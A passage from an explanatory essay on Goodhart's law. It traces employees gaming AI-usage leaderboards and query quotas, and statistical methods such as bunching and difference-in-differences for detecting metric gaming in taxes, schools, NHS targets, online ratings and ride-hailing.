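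Amazon named its ranking KiroRank, after its AI programming tool. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, summarising a Financial Times report from May, described a target for more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI each week. Some staff gave agents needless tasks to raise their token counts. Officially the counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that "managers are looking at it". In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company does not require teams to use AI tools or track usage as a performance metric. A target for developers as a group may be compatible with that statement, but the distinction would matter little to a developer whose manager watches the numbers.

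Most coverage of Amazon repeats a single Financial Times report and adds little independent support. 404 Media spoke to staff itself, and several admitted cheating. One had done so after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday quotes another employee who called maximising throughput "the most fun I've had at work", which recalls the machinists for whom making out had become a game. None of these reports gives the number of people who inflated their counts.

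Amazon officially said it closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its aim of getting staff to use AI, according to 404 Media. Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, partly confirmed this. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that he told staff the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but led people to inflate their consumption, which cost Amazon money. The company also said that a group of employees had built the leaderboard and that it was never an approved tool.

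The needless tasks are adversarial gaming, but the token count would have been a poor measure of output even without them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) examined token spending at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, where use was voluntary and no target applied. Spending was only loosely related to what engineers accomplished. The paper cites figures from the analytics firm Jellyfish in which ten times the spending goes with about 40 per cent more output. Much of a high count must therefore come from something other than output, such as the kind of task or the engineer's habits. This is the same problem as the lucky picker's, except that habits persist, so averaging over more weeks won't remove their effect.

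The top of the ranking also looks like extremal Goodhart. The Deccan Herald columnist used a coding agent for four or five hours a day for a time and used only a few million tokens in total. An entrepreneur he quotes says a single agent running nonstop can use 700 million a week. Meta's top user would have needed about 94 such agents running all month. Low token counts may show how much of the working day someone spends with AI, but a count as high as the top user's mostly reflects how many agents are running.

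The 60 trillion tokens average about 700 million per employee, and the top user consumed roughly 400 times that. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, it matters whether this thick tail belongs to the goal or to the error. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Even if he is right, a tenfold difference in productivity cannot account for a 400-fold difference in tokens.

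Cause and effect are also uncertain in the case of Bosworth's engineer. Able engineers may use many tokens because they have many ideas worth building. If so, urging other engineers to use as many tokens won't give them such ideas. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* advises companies not to expect spending targets to raise output much.

Whether the leaderboards failed depends on their goal. Gil Luria, an analyst interviewed in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026), disliked Amazon's approach but granted that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million for logging a million prompts in a year. Staff reached the target four months early, The Irish Times reports. The chief executive said the firm just wanted people to use the technology and cared less about what they did with it. A count of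 prompts measures that goal almost directly. Amazon could claim the same success if it only wanted to get developers started, but not if it wanted them to do better work.

### Overlap and remedies

Manheim and Garrabrant write that their four types often occur together. The token counts fit all four. The boundaries between them are also loose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure.

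The adversarial type overlaps with the others because regressional, extremal and causal describe how the link between metric and goal breaks, whereas adversarial describes who breaks it. It therefore covers nearly all deliberate gaming, including faked keystrokes, needless agents and orders refused to protect a rating, which otherwise have little in common. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the category is too broad and proposes dividing it. One division would separate incentives that aim at the wrong result from those that go wrong only locally, such as a tax that jumps at a certain income. Cases where the agent controls the report might form another group. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, an investigator who finds gaming still has to identify which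 weakness the worker used.

Output restriction fits less well. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's goals, so the agent tries to raise it. Roy's workmates kept their output down because they were thinking about the piece price management would set next. The broader definition of an agent with different goals still covers them, but the model would need a second period to explain their behavior.

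The types are most useful for choosing remedies. For noise, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend Bayesian estimation. Here, that means starting from what is known about pickers in general and moving the estimate only part of the way toward one surprising week's result, as the halving did. They treat extremal failure as an extrapolation problem and think it is harder to anticipate, since data from the ordinary range may contain no warning. An employer can raise a target in small steps and inspect the work at each one. To catch a causal failure, it could give a randomly chosen half of its engineers a token target and compare what the two halves produce.

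None of this stops an employee who fakes the record. The employer has to lower the stakes or count something harder to fake, and neither fixes the other problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* argues that removing a leaderboard addresses the gaming but leaves token spending as weak a measure of output as before. Harsher penalties for low scores can make the measure worse, because they push honest workers further into the range where speed no longer indicates skill.

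Some remedies help with several types at once. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes rewarding verified results per unit of cost, with penalties for defective work. In its simulation on programming tasks, AI agents told to get correct results cheaply used far fewer tokens than agents told to maximise their use, and did slightly better on the tasks. But the agents were following explicit instructions, so the simulation doesn't test how employees would respond to a bonus. Amazon has taken a step in this direction by replacing token counts with "normalised deployments", which heise describes as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure is closer to the goal, but someone still has to decide which code is meaningful, and developers have a reason to influence that decision.

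## Detecting gaming in the data

Researchers can often estimate how common gaming is from the records alone, because gaming leaves patterns that ordinary work would not produce. Interviews like those that exposed the token leaderboards can't provide this estimate.

### How to measure a spike

Suppose a platform pays couriers a bonus for completing 100 deliveries in a week. If couriers respond to the bonus, unusually many will finish the week at 100 or just above, and unusually few just below. Economists call this pile-up "bunching".

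To measure it, an analyst first plots the number of couriers in each narrow range, or bin, of weekly deliveries. She then fits a smooth curve to the bins too far from 100 for the bonus to matter, and extends it across the bins in between to estimate how many couriers each would have held without the bonus. In the invented figures below, the curve is a straight line that falls by ten couriers per bin.

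| Deliveries in the week | Couriers expected | Couriers observed |
|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | 80 | 80 |
| 85–89 | 70 | 45 |
| 90–94 | 60 | 10 |
| 95–99 | 50 | 5 |
| 100–104 | 40 | 160 |
| 105–109 | 30 | 30 |

The last step is to compute the excess mass in the bin just past the threshold:

(observed − expected) ÷ expected = (160 − 40) ÷ 40 = 3.

Of the 160 couriers in that bin, 40 would have finished there anyway. The 120 extra couriers match the number missing from the three bins below 100, which suggests that the bonus moved people up. The analyst still can't tell which couriers moved, or how. Some may have worked an extra hour, while others may have picked short trips or marked parcels as delivered before they were.

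The excess also depends on the width of the bins. If the analyst merges the top two bins, she finds 190 couriers where she expected 70, and the excess falls from 3 to 1.7 although nobody's behaviour has changed.

Economists developed this method to study taxes. Kleven's review, *Bunching* (2016), distinguishes notches from kinks. A notch is a threshold where the reward jumps, as when the hundredth delivery earns a bonus, while a kink is one where only the rate changes, as when income above a threshold is taxed at a higher rate.

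Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied the method to American tax returns. He found clear bunching around the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for people on low earnings, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could account for this, since employers report their employees' wages to the tax authority, while the self-employed have more control over the figure they report. A spike that appears only among people who can alter the record is better evidence of manipulation than a spike among everyone, though it isn't conclusive here because the self-employed also have more freedom to choose their hours.

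### Spikes that come from something else

People who fill in their own timesheets tend to write 40 hours rather than 39.6, so a spike at 40 may appear even if there is no reward for reaching it. An analyst can check for similar spikes at 30 and 50, where there is no reward. She can also check whether the spike moves when the employer changes the threshold.

Honest effort can produce a spike too. Kuhn and Yu, in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail sales teams that received a lump-sum bonus at one level of sales and a higher commission rate at several others. Average sales were higher on days when the bonus or a higher rate was within reach. Sales bunched heavily at the bonus, as standard theory predicts. They also bunched where the commission rate rose, which is odd, because a team that has just reached a higher rate earns more from the next sale and so has more reason to keep selling.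 Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams treated these points as goals, much as Roy's machinists made a game of reaching their quota. A team that sells more to reach a goal has improved its work and isn't gaming the metric.

The estimate of what would have happened without the threshold can also be wrong. Marx (2018) shows in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* that standard methods can be inaccurate when a person's figure depends on earlier ones, or when some people respond to a threshold by dropping out. These methods overestimated bunching in his data on charities. In the courier example, someone who expects to miss the bonus might take the week off. The bins below 100 would then contain fewer couriers even though nobody had moved up. Marx recommends following the same people or organisations over time, which would show whether the missing couriers reached 100 or stayed at home.

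### Sales that close just before the deadline

When a bonus depends on a quarterly or annual total, workers can also raise the bonus by changing when they record their results. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Ordinary seasonal changes in business, such as a Christmas rush, don't explain this pattern.

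The dip after the year end suggests that salespeople bring forward some sales that would have happened anyway. They may also work harder as the deadline approaches and rest afterwards, which would produce the same dip. Oyer's earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, reported that average prices in many industries were substantially lower near the end of the fiscal year. Those lower prices could not account for the whole surge in revenue.

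Prices give a better idea of what the surge costs the employer. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, examined a leading vendor of business software whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 20 per cent on anything above that. A salesperson has already sold $1 million when a customer offers to buy $500,000 of software next quarter at full price. If she waits and sells nothing else next quarter, she'll earn $25,000 on the deal. If she offers 30 per cent off for signing today, the price falls to $350,000 but she earns $70,000. The vendor loses $150,000 in revenue and pays her $45,000 more.

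Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

That is a large loss, but it comes from one company with a steep commission scheme. Steenburgh found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder, and that timing games mattered less. A surge before a deadline may therefore reflect extra effort at one company and costly discounts at another, and an analyst can't tell which from sales volume alone.

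### Answer sheets that match too well

Teachers who alter their pupils' answers leave different traces. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for these traces in data from Chicago's public schools. The data were Iowa Test scores for pupils in the third to seventh grades, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In California, according to the same digest, teachers at schools with large test-score gains could qualify for as much as $25,000 in merit pay.

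Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with two kinds of evidence. The first was an unusually large rise in scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils who really learned more should keep most of their gains, whereas a boost from altered answers disappears on the next test. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets.

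Deciding which matches are suspicious takes some care. If two pupils guess at six questions with four options each, they will give the same six answers about once in 4,096 tries. A class of 25 contains 300 pairs of pupils, so the chance that at least one pair will match on a given run of six questions is roughly 7 per cent. One matching pair therefore proves little. It would be practically impossible for ten pupils to make the same six guesses by luck, but they might all have learned the same mistake from the same lesson. It helps to combine matching answers with evidence that the class's gains disappear a year later, because a shared lesson doesn't explain that loss.

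Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true rate could be higher because a teacher who corrects a few scattered answers leaves no block of altered answers to detect. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which makes it harder to blame the results on a fixed number of dishonest teachers.

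The same approach could work on scanner or keyboard logs. A person's keystrokes come at irregular intervals, so a key press every 30 seconds for six hours probably comes from a machine. But an employee who knows this can buy a device that varies the interval.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services in the United Kingdom had a target of reaching 75 per cent of category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England had used this target since 1996, but it became a key part of ambulance services' star ratings only in 2002. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the BMJ, compares 17 English services that have figures for the whole period. In the year to March 2000, only one exceeded 75 per cent and two were below 40 per cent. In the year to March 2005, 14 exceeded 75 per cent and the worst reached 71 per cent.

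The other UK countries shared England's ambulance response-time target but did not rank their services by it. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only England met the target. The others missed it by so much that the English system would have publicly labelled their services as failing. This is good evidence that the ratings had some effect, but it doesn't establish that ambulances arrived sooner.

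If ambulance response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall unevenly with each minute after the peak, a pattern Bevan and Hood call a "noisy decline". Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as quicker than they were. An official inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

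Honest effort is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the sales teams. A team can see its running total and push for one more sale, but a crew in traffic has little control over whether it arrives after 7 minutes 50 seconds or 8 minutes 10. Better dispatching should speed up journeys of many lengths, so it is also unlikely to explain a cluster of arrivals in the last permitted minute.

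The spike also captures only part of the gaming. Services disagreed about when the clock started and which calls counted, and the share of emergency calls they logged as category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. Some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases in category A. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people in eight minutes. Rural patients would then wait longer, but the recorded times would be accurate.

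### The four-hour target in emergency departments

From December 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 per cent in November 2010.

Hospitals faced fines as well as the threat to their managers' jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the $140 it earned from an average visit. Hospitals installed software that tracked how long each patient had been there, and one medical student wrote that a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

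Bevan and Hood recorded several ways hospitals gamed the target in its early years. Many drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, which may have delayed ambulances in reaching other seriously ill people. Researchers also found a peak in the recorded times at four hours, though it was much less pronounced than the ambulance spike.

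According to official figures, 96 per cent of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, compared with 77 per cent in a survey of patients. But the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour target affected patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving has a very large spike just before four hours. To estimate how long visits would have lasted without the target, they sorted visits into ten-minute bins and fitted a curve to those under 180 minutes and over 400. By this estimate, the target cut the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those in the affected range. Patients who stayed under four hours only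 because of the target left 59 minutes sooner on average.

Hospitals might have produced the spike by recording false times. To test this, Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digit of each recorded stay. True times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, whereas people who invent times tend to favour some digits. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. They also noted that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and argued that hospitals willing to falsify times would have falsified a few more to avoid the fines. Neither check can detect time that patients spend waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock starts only when a patient enters the department.

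#### Separating changed patients from changed treatment

The target also coincided with a spike in hospital admissions at four hours, but the spike alone doesn't show that doctors were admitting people unnecessarily. Patients with longer stays tend to need admission more often, so shortening their stays to just under four hours raises the admission rate at that point even if doctors' decisions don't change. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect, and they use "distortion effect" for a change in how doctors treat the same patients.

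For example, suppose 100 patients leave just before four hours. Without the target, 70 would still have left then and the other 30 would have left later. Doctors would have admitted 30 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, so the expected admission rate for all 100 is 36 per cent. If doctors actually admit 41 per cent, the extra five percentage points are distortion.

The real distortion was similar in size. The target raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent of the expected rate. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. But across all patients, Gruber and colleagues found no significant rise in days spent in hospital or procedures performed. They conclude that hospitals made many of the extra admissions as placeholders, moving patients to a ward to stop the clock. The government still paid for these admissions, and its spending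 on inpatient care for the affected patients rose by about 5 per cent.

A placeholder admission is gaming by the definition used here. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among patients the target affected, to roughly 25 per 1,000 instead of 29. The reduction shrank to about 3 per cent after a year. Assuming the benefit lasted only one year, each year of life saved cost the government about $43,000. Gruber and colleagues kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14 per cent in the version they published in 2023.

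#### How far to trust the mortality estimate

The result holds only if the patients whom hospitals hurried were similar to those who stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried healthier patients, deaths would look lower even if hurrying saved no lives. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups on characteristics that doctors can't change, and found them similar in age and in how often they had arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Staff also had little opportunity to choose whom to hurry, since a department typically had only three or four patients approaching the limit at once and about as many doctors on duty. The groups could still have differed in ways that the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked that day.

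Shorter stays are more likely than extra admissions to have caused the fall in deaths. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, stays shortened and deaths fell the most in the most severe groups, but admissions rose no more there than in the others. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. On the economics website VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are strong evidence but don't prove the cause.

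The estimate also doesn't measure the full effect of introducing the policy, because it compares hospitals' results with what they would have been without the four-hour incentive but with the same staff and tracking software. It doesn't count harm to people outside the emergency department either, such as patients whose operations a hospital cancelled to free up staff.

Even so, the case is strong evidence against treating a spike as proof of harm. The spike shows that hospitals responded to the threshold, and the placeholder admissions show that part of the response was gaming. But the same pressure made doctors act sooner, and for very ill patients this probably mattered more than an unnecessary night on a ward. To find out whether a target did harm, researchers have to measure the outcome it was meant to improve, and few workplaces have one as clear as survival.

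### Gaming without a threshold

Much gaming leaves no spike in the data. Meta's token leaderboard had no threshold, since every extra token could improve an employee's rank. Amazon's cutoff for its slowest five per cent of pickers moves each week with everyone's speed, so a picker can't aim just past it. In such cases the inflated figures spread across the distribution, and an analyst who fits a smooth curve to them will treat the gaming as normal.

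Gaming doesn't always produce a spike, even when the threshold is fixed. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the eight-minute clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them. A motorbike that arrives after five minutes is recorded at five, so it doesn't add to a spike at eight. An analyst would find this problem only by timing the arrival of a vehicle that could carry the patient.

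## What happens when the stakes attached to a metric change

Some gaming leaves no spike in the data, such as sending a motorbike to stop the ambulance response clock. It is easier to detect when an employer changes the stakes, because an analyst can then compare the same people's work under the old and new stakes. The analyst still needs a second measure of the work to compare with the metric.

Goodhart's law predicts that a metric becomes less informative when the stakes attached to it rise, so changing the stakes is the most direct test of the law. If the law is right, the metric should become more informative again when the stakes fall.

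### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Comparing one group before and after a change is risky, because other things change too. Suppose a company requires its staff to send a set number of questions to an AI assistant each month, and one branch later lowers the quota. An analyst counts the pointless questions that the average employee sends.

| | June | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
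| Branch that lowered its target in July | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Branch that kept its target | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The analyst can estimate the effect of the lower target by subtracting the other branch's change from the first branch's, a method called difference-in-differences. The first branch lost 25 pointless questions, while the other lost five without any change of target, perhaps because people were on holiday. She would therefore estimate that the lower target removed 20. Looking only at the first branch would overstate the effect because it would ignore the fall in the other branch. Comparing the two branches only in August would show a gap of ten, which is too small because the first branch started with more pointless questions.

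This comparison assumes that the two branches' figures would have changed by the same amount if neither had lowered its target. Nobody can observe that directly, but an analyst can check whether the figures rose and fell together in earlier months. She should also look for anything else that changed in only one branch.

With many branches and months, economists estimate the same quantity with an equation:

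outcome = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if the branch has the lower target, 0 if not) + error.

The first term removes lasting differences between people, and the second removes anything that affects the whole company in a given month. β then measures the effect of the lower target.

### Two hundred queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this method to study a large Chinese maker of medical devices. On 1 March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of them had sent it a query.

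On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. By the end of April, 46 per cent of staff had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had. The order covered every branch at once, so there is no comparison group, but a threefold rise in a month is hard to explain any other way. About four in ten employees had still never sent a query by the end of June, despite the threat of a fine.

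Those who did use the assistant mostly stopped once they had met the target. An active user's monthly total was exactly 200 queries in 12 per cent of cases, and no more than 220 in 95 per cent. Each working day accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries in the first half of the month, rising to 7 or 8 per cent in the last few days.

Earlier studies of bunching and deadlines relied on patterns like these. Gong and colleagues could also read the queries. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had already sent that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or unrelated to the job. They gave the model the employee's position and department but not the date or the branch's target. Its classifications agreed well with the majority view of three human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries.

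By this measure, 31 per cent of queries under the 200 target were repeated or off-task. The true share of filler was probably higher, because the measure would miss repeated questions with one word changed and work-related questions that served no purpose. For example, someone who is 60 queries short on the 29th might ask for the specifications of products she has sold for years. The measure could also overcount filler, since people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. But the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common when the target fell, although the assistant had not changed.

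### Halving the target

After three months, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without having looked at what people were asking. The fine stayed in place but became much easier to avoid, so there was less pressure to inflate the count.

The natural experiment arose because the company announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, while others took it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 were still enforcing the 200 target at the end of the year. Many people in those 15 branches kept sending about 200 queries a month, so hearing about the lower target had evidently not changed what they thought they had to do.

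Where the target fell from 200 to 100, the spike moved with it, and 11 per cent of active users' monthly totals were exactly 100. More people also continued past the target. A quarter of monthly totals exceeded 110, whereas 5 per cent had exceeded 220 under the old target. The share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31 to 18 per cent. The count had regained some of its value as a guide to real use, which is what Goodhart's law would predict.

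The difference-in-differences estimates separate the effect of the lower target from everything else that happened in those months.

| Monthly effect of the lower target, per employee | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |

The total number of queries fell by about 30 per cent of the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. The average was only about 96 queries a month because it includes employees who sent none.

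Before the change, employees averaged 88 queries a month in the branches that later switched and 67 in those that never did. With so few branches, this gap could be chance, and difference-in-differences removes any gap that stays constant. A gap that was already widening or narrowing would be a bigger problem, but Gong and colleagues found no sign of one in the months before each switch. Nothing they measured about the branches predicted which would switch early.

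The estimate of how much useful activity disappeared along with the filler is less certain. The interval in the last row includes a loss of 14 work-related queries a month, and when Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, the estimated loss grew from 2.7 to 8.7. On that estimate, repeated and off-task queries still account for about 73 per cent of the fall.

The small average change also combines two opposite changes. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month cut their work-related queries by about 20 a month when the target fell, while everyone else increased theirs by about 14. Part of this split may be regression to the mean, because choosing people by one high month includes some whose usual level is lower. But it also fits the suspicion that many queries that looked legitimate had been filler. Queries with the maximum score for relevance to the employee's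 job rose by 11.5 a month, which would be odd if the lower target had discouraged serious use.

None of this shows that the company should have had no target. Hardly anyone used the assistant while it was voluntary, and the study compares a demanding target only with a milder one. If the company only wanted people to try the assistant, the order to send 200 queries largely worked. But the resulting count badly overstated how much AI had become part of people's work.

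### The rise in sales

Query logs can't be used to tell whether anyone worked better, so Gong and colleagues used monthly sales figures for more than 500 salespeople. The query target did not directly affect these figures. Sales rose by 7 per cent when a branch lowered its query target.

The salespeople worked in only eight branches, so one unusual branch could have distorted the result. Gong and colleagues dropped each branch in turn and got similar estimates. A statistical test designed for small numbers of groups gave a range of 1 to 14 per cent for the effect. A rise therefore looks likely, but its size is very uncertain.

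Two further calculations cast doubt on an effect as large as 7 per cent. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. The lower target removed 28 such queries per salesperson per month, which by that measure should have raised sales by 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. The time saved also suggests a smaller effect. If each query takes two minutes, the average salesperson got back less than an hour a month.

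The other nine-tenths may have come from timing, since salespeople rushed to fill the quota in the last days of the month, when this could have kept them from closing sales. Relief from an irritating rule may also have helped. Or the branches that acted promptly on the memo may have had better managers, who then improved sales in other ways, although sales at these branches had not visibly diverged from the others before the switch. There isn't enough data to separate these explanations. The safest conclusion is that salespeople sent far fewer queries without selling less.

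### Private ratings that became public

In the Chinese company, the people who faced the fine inflated the count themselves. With customer ratings, the worker's livelihood depends on a number that somebody else enters. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings rose substantially in five online marketplaces. They had detailed records from one, a large site where employers hire freelancers for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, and attributed much of its increase to employers giving higher ratings without being more satisfied.

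The 2020 working paper of *Reputation Inflation* reports that employers' average rating of finished jobs on the site, on a scale of one to five stars, rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. By then, 85 per cent of jobs received a perfect score. To check whether freelancers had simply got better, Filippas and colleagues looked at employers' written comments. They trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the words alone, then applied it to later ones. By early 2016 the average comment would have earned 4.25 stars under the old standard, but employers were giving 4.86. The average had started at 3.96, so about two-thirds of the rise was inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

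The two-thirds figure depends on the method. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed 35 to 45 per cent of the rise, or more, to inflation. If the comments have become more flattering too, both estimates are too low.

A slow rise over nine years is weak evidence about its cause. Better evidence comes from a second rating, which the site began to collect alongside the public stars and promised to keep private. At first the site asked employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent still gave four stars or more in public, while hardly anyone combined a favourable private answer with a low public rating.

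From June 2014, the private question used a 0-to-10 scale. Over the following months, the private scores gradually fell while the public stars for the same jobs rose slightly. In March 2015, the site announced that it would show each freelancer's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers couldn't work out who had given which score.

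The private scores began to rise at once, but employers' comments barely became warmer. If employers had been using the new information to hire better people, the comments should have improved as well. Relative to what the comments predicted, scores rose by 0.13 points on average. In the analysis that Filippas and colleagues prefer, which follows the same employers over time, the gap grew by 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.01 each month.

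These are small movements on a ten-point scale, about 8 per cent of the usual variation in the gap between score and comment. They are too small to show that the private score had become useless within a year. The change also affected every freelancer on the site, so the comparison is between two measures of the same jobs rather than two groups of people. The comparison does establish the direction of the change, with employers scoring more generously than their comments justified once the scores had consequences.

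The freelancers had done nothing to cause this, because the raters distorted the number on their behalf. Most discussion of Goodhart's law assumes that the person under pressure does the distorting. A platform that looked for dishonest freelancers would find none, even though its measure had become worse.

### What a bad rating costs the person who gives it

An employer might avoid giving a low rating because she fears an angry reply or doesn't want to damage someone's prospects. Grouping scores in batches of five to hide individual ratings should have removed most of the fear of an angry reply, yet scores still rose. Filippas and colleagues conclude that reluctance to do harm matters a good deal, but concede that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

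Their model of the decision is simple. An employer gets a benefit b from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, whether as guilt or as inconvenience. After a bad job she gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw.

While the second rating was private, Δw was close to zero and almost everyone could afford to be honest. Publishing the averages raised Δw.

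The size of Δw depends on how other employers rate. Suppose half of all freelancers are good and succeed in 80 per cent of jobs, the rest succeed in 20 per cent, and employers pay each freelancer the success rate they expect. If all ratings are honest, a freelancer with a good rating earns 0.68 and one with a bad rating earns 0.32, so a bad rating costs 0.36. If nearly everyone gets a good rating however the job goes, employers learn almost nothing from it and pay only about 0.50, so a bad rating costs about 0.18.

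An employer with b = 0.1 and c = 0.5 lies when other raters are honest, because a bad rating would leave her 0.18 worse off. When the others lie, it would leave her 0.09 worse off, so she tells the truth. With many such employers, the market settles somewhere in between, and some honest ratings remain.

In this model, lying becomes less tempting as it spreads. Filippas and colleagues describe the opposite effect on the real five-star scale. As perfect scores become normal, a once-respectable four starts to hurt a worker's reputation, so an employer who would have given a four without hesitation now gives a five. The basic model can't reproduce this because it has only two grades, and so no middle grade whose meaning could change.

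Both accounts imply that inflation should be worst where a rating is personal and affects someone's income. Ratings of films and restaurants are more spread out, whereas nearly 90 per cent of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 had five stars, according to research cited in the working paper. This is only weak support, because people differ from films in many other ways. But it suggests a limit to what a platform can achieve by raising the stakes on customer ratings, since customers are less likely to give a low score if they know it could put a driver out of work.

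### Uber's acceptance rules in California

Ride-hailing drivers control one of their metrics, the acceptance rate. The platform's goal is to pick up passengers quickly. If the nearest driver is four minutes away and declines, the app has to find another, who may be eight minutes away.

In December 2019, Uber announced in *Keeping you in the driver's seat* that acceptance rates would no longer affect California drivers' status in Uber Pro, its rewards programme. Ratings and cancellations still counted. Drivers would also see the destination and estimated fare before they accepted a trip. A new state law that aimed to reclassify many gig workers as employees was coming into force, and Uber wanted to show that its drivers were independent.

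Drivers who can't see a trip's destination have little to gain from declining it, because they are choosing more or less blindly. Once they can see the destination and lose nothing by declining, they can turn down every poorly paid trip. This is task selection but not gaming, because they no longer have any reason to care about their acceptance rate.

Sixteen months later, in April 2021, Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* reported that cancellations by riders in California had risen 117 per cent in a year. An update in May reported a 56 per cent increase in pick-up times. Uber said too many drivers were picking out lucrative rides and declining the rest, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*.

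Pick-up times and cancellations are useful measures here because they are closer to the goal than the acceptance rate is. But both figures come from Uber, which was defending an unpopular reversal. Uber also had less need by then to show that its drivers were independent, because in November 2020 California voters had approved an Uber-backed ballot measure confirming that drivers were not employees.

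The 117 per cent figure is very weak evidence about acceptance rules, mainly because so much else had changed. In January 2020 Uber capped its own fee on ordinary trips at 25 per cent of the fare, altered its promotions and stopped giving riders a fixed price in advance. The Los Angeles Times, in *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (2020), reported a trial in which drivers at three airports could charge up to five times the normal rate. Then the pandemic began. Uber linked the cancellations mainly to pricing, noting that 80 per cent of riders matched with a driver who charged extra turned down the fare and did not ask again.

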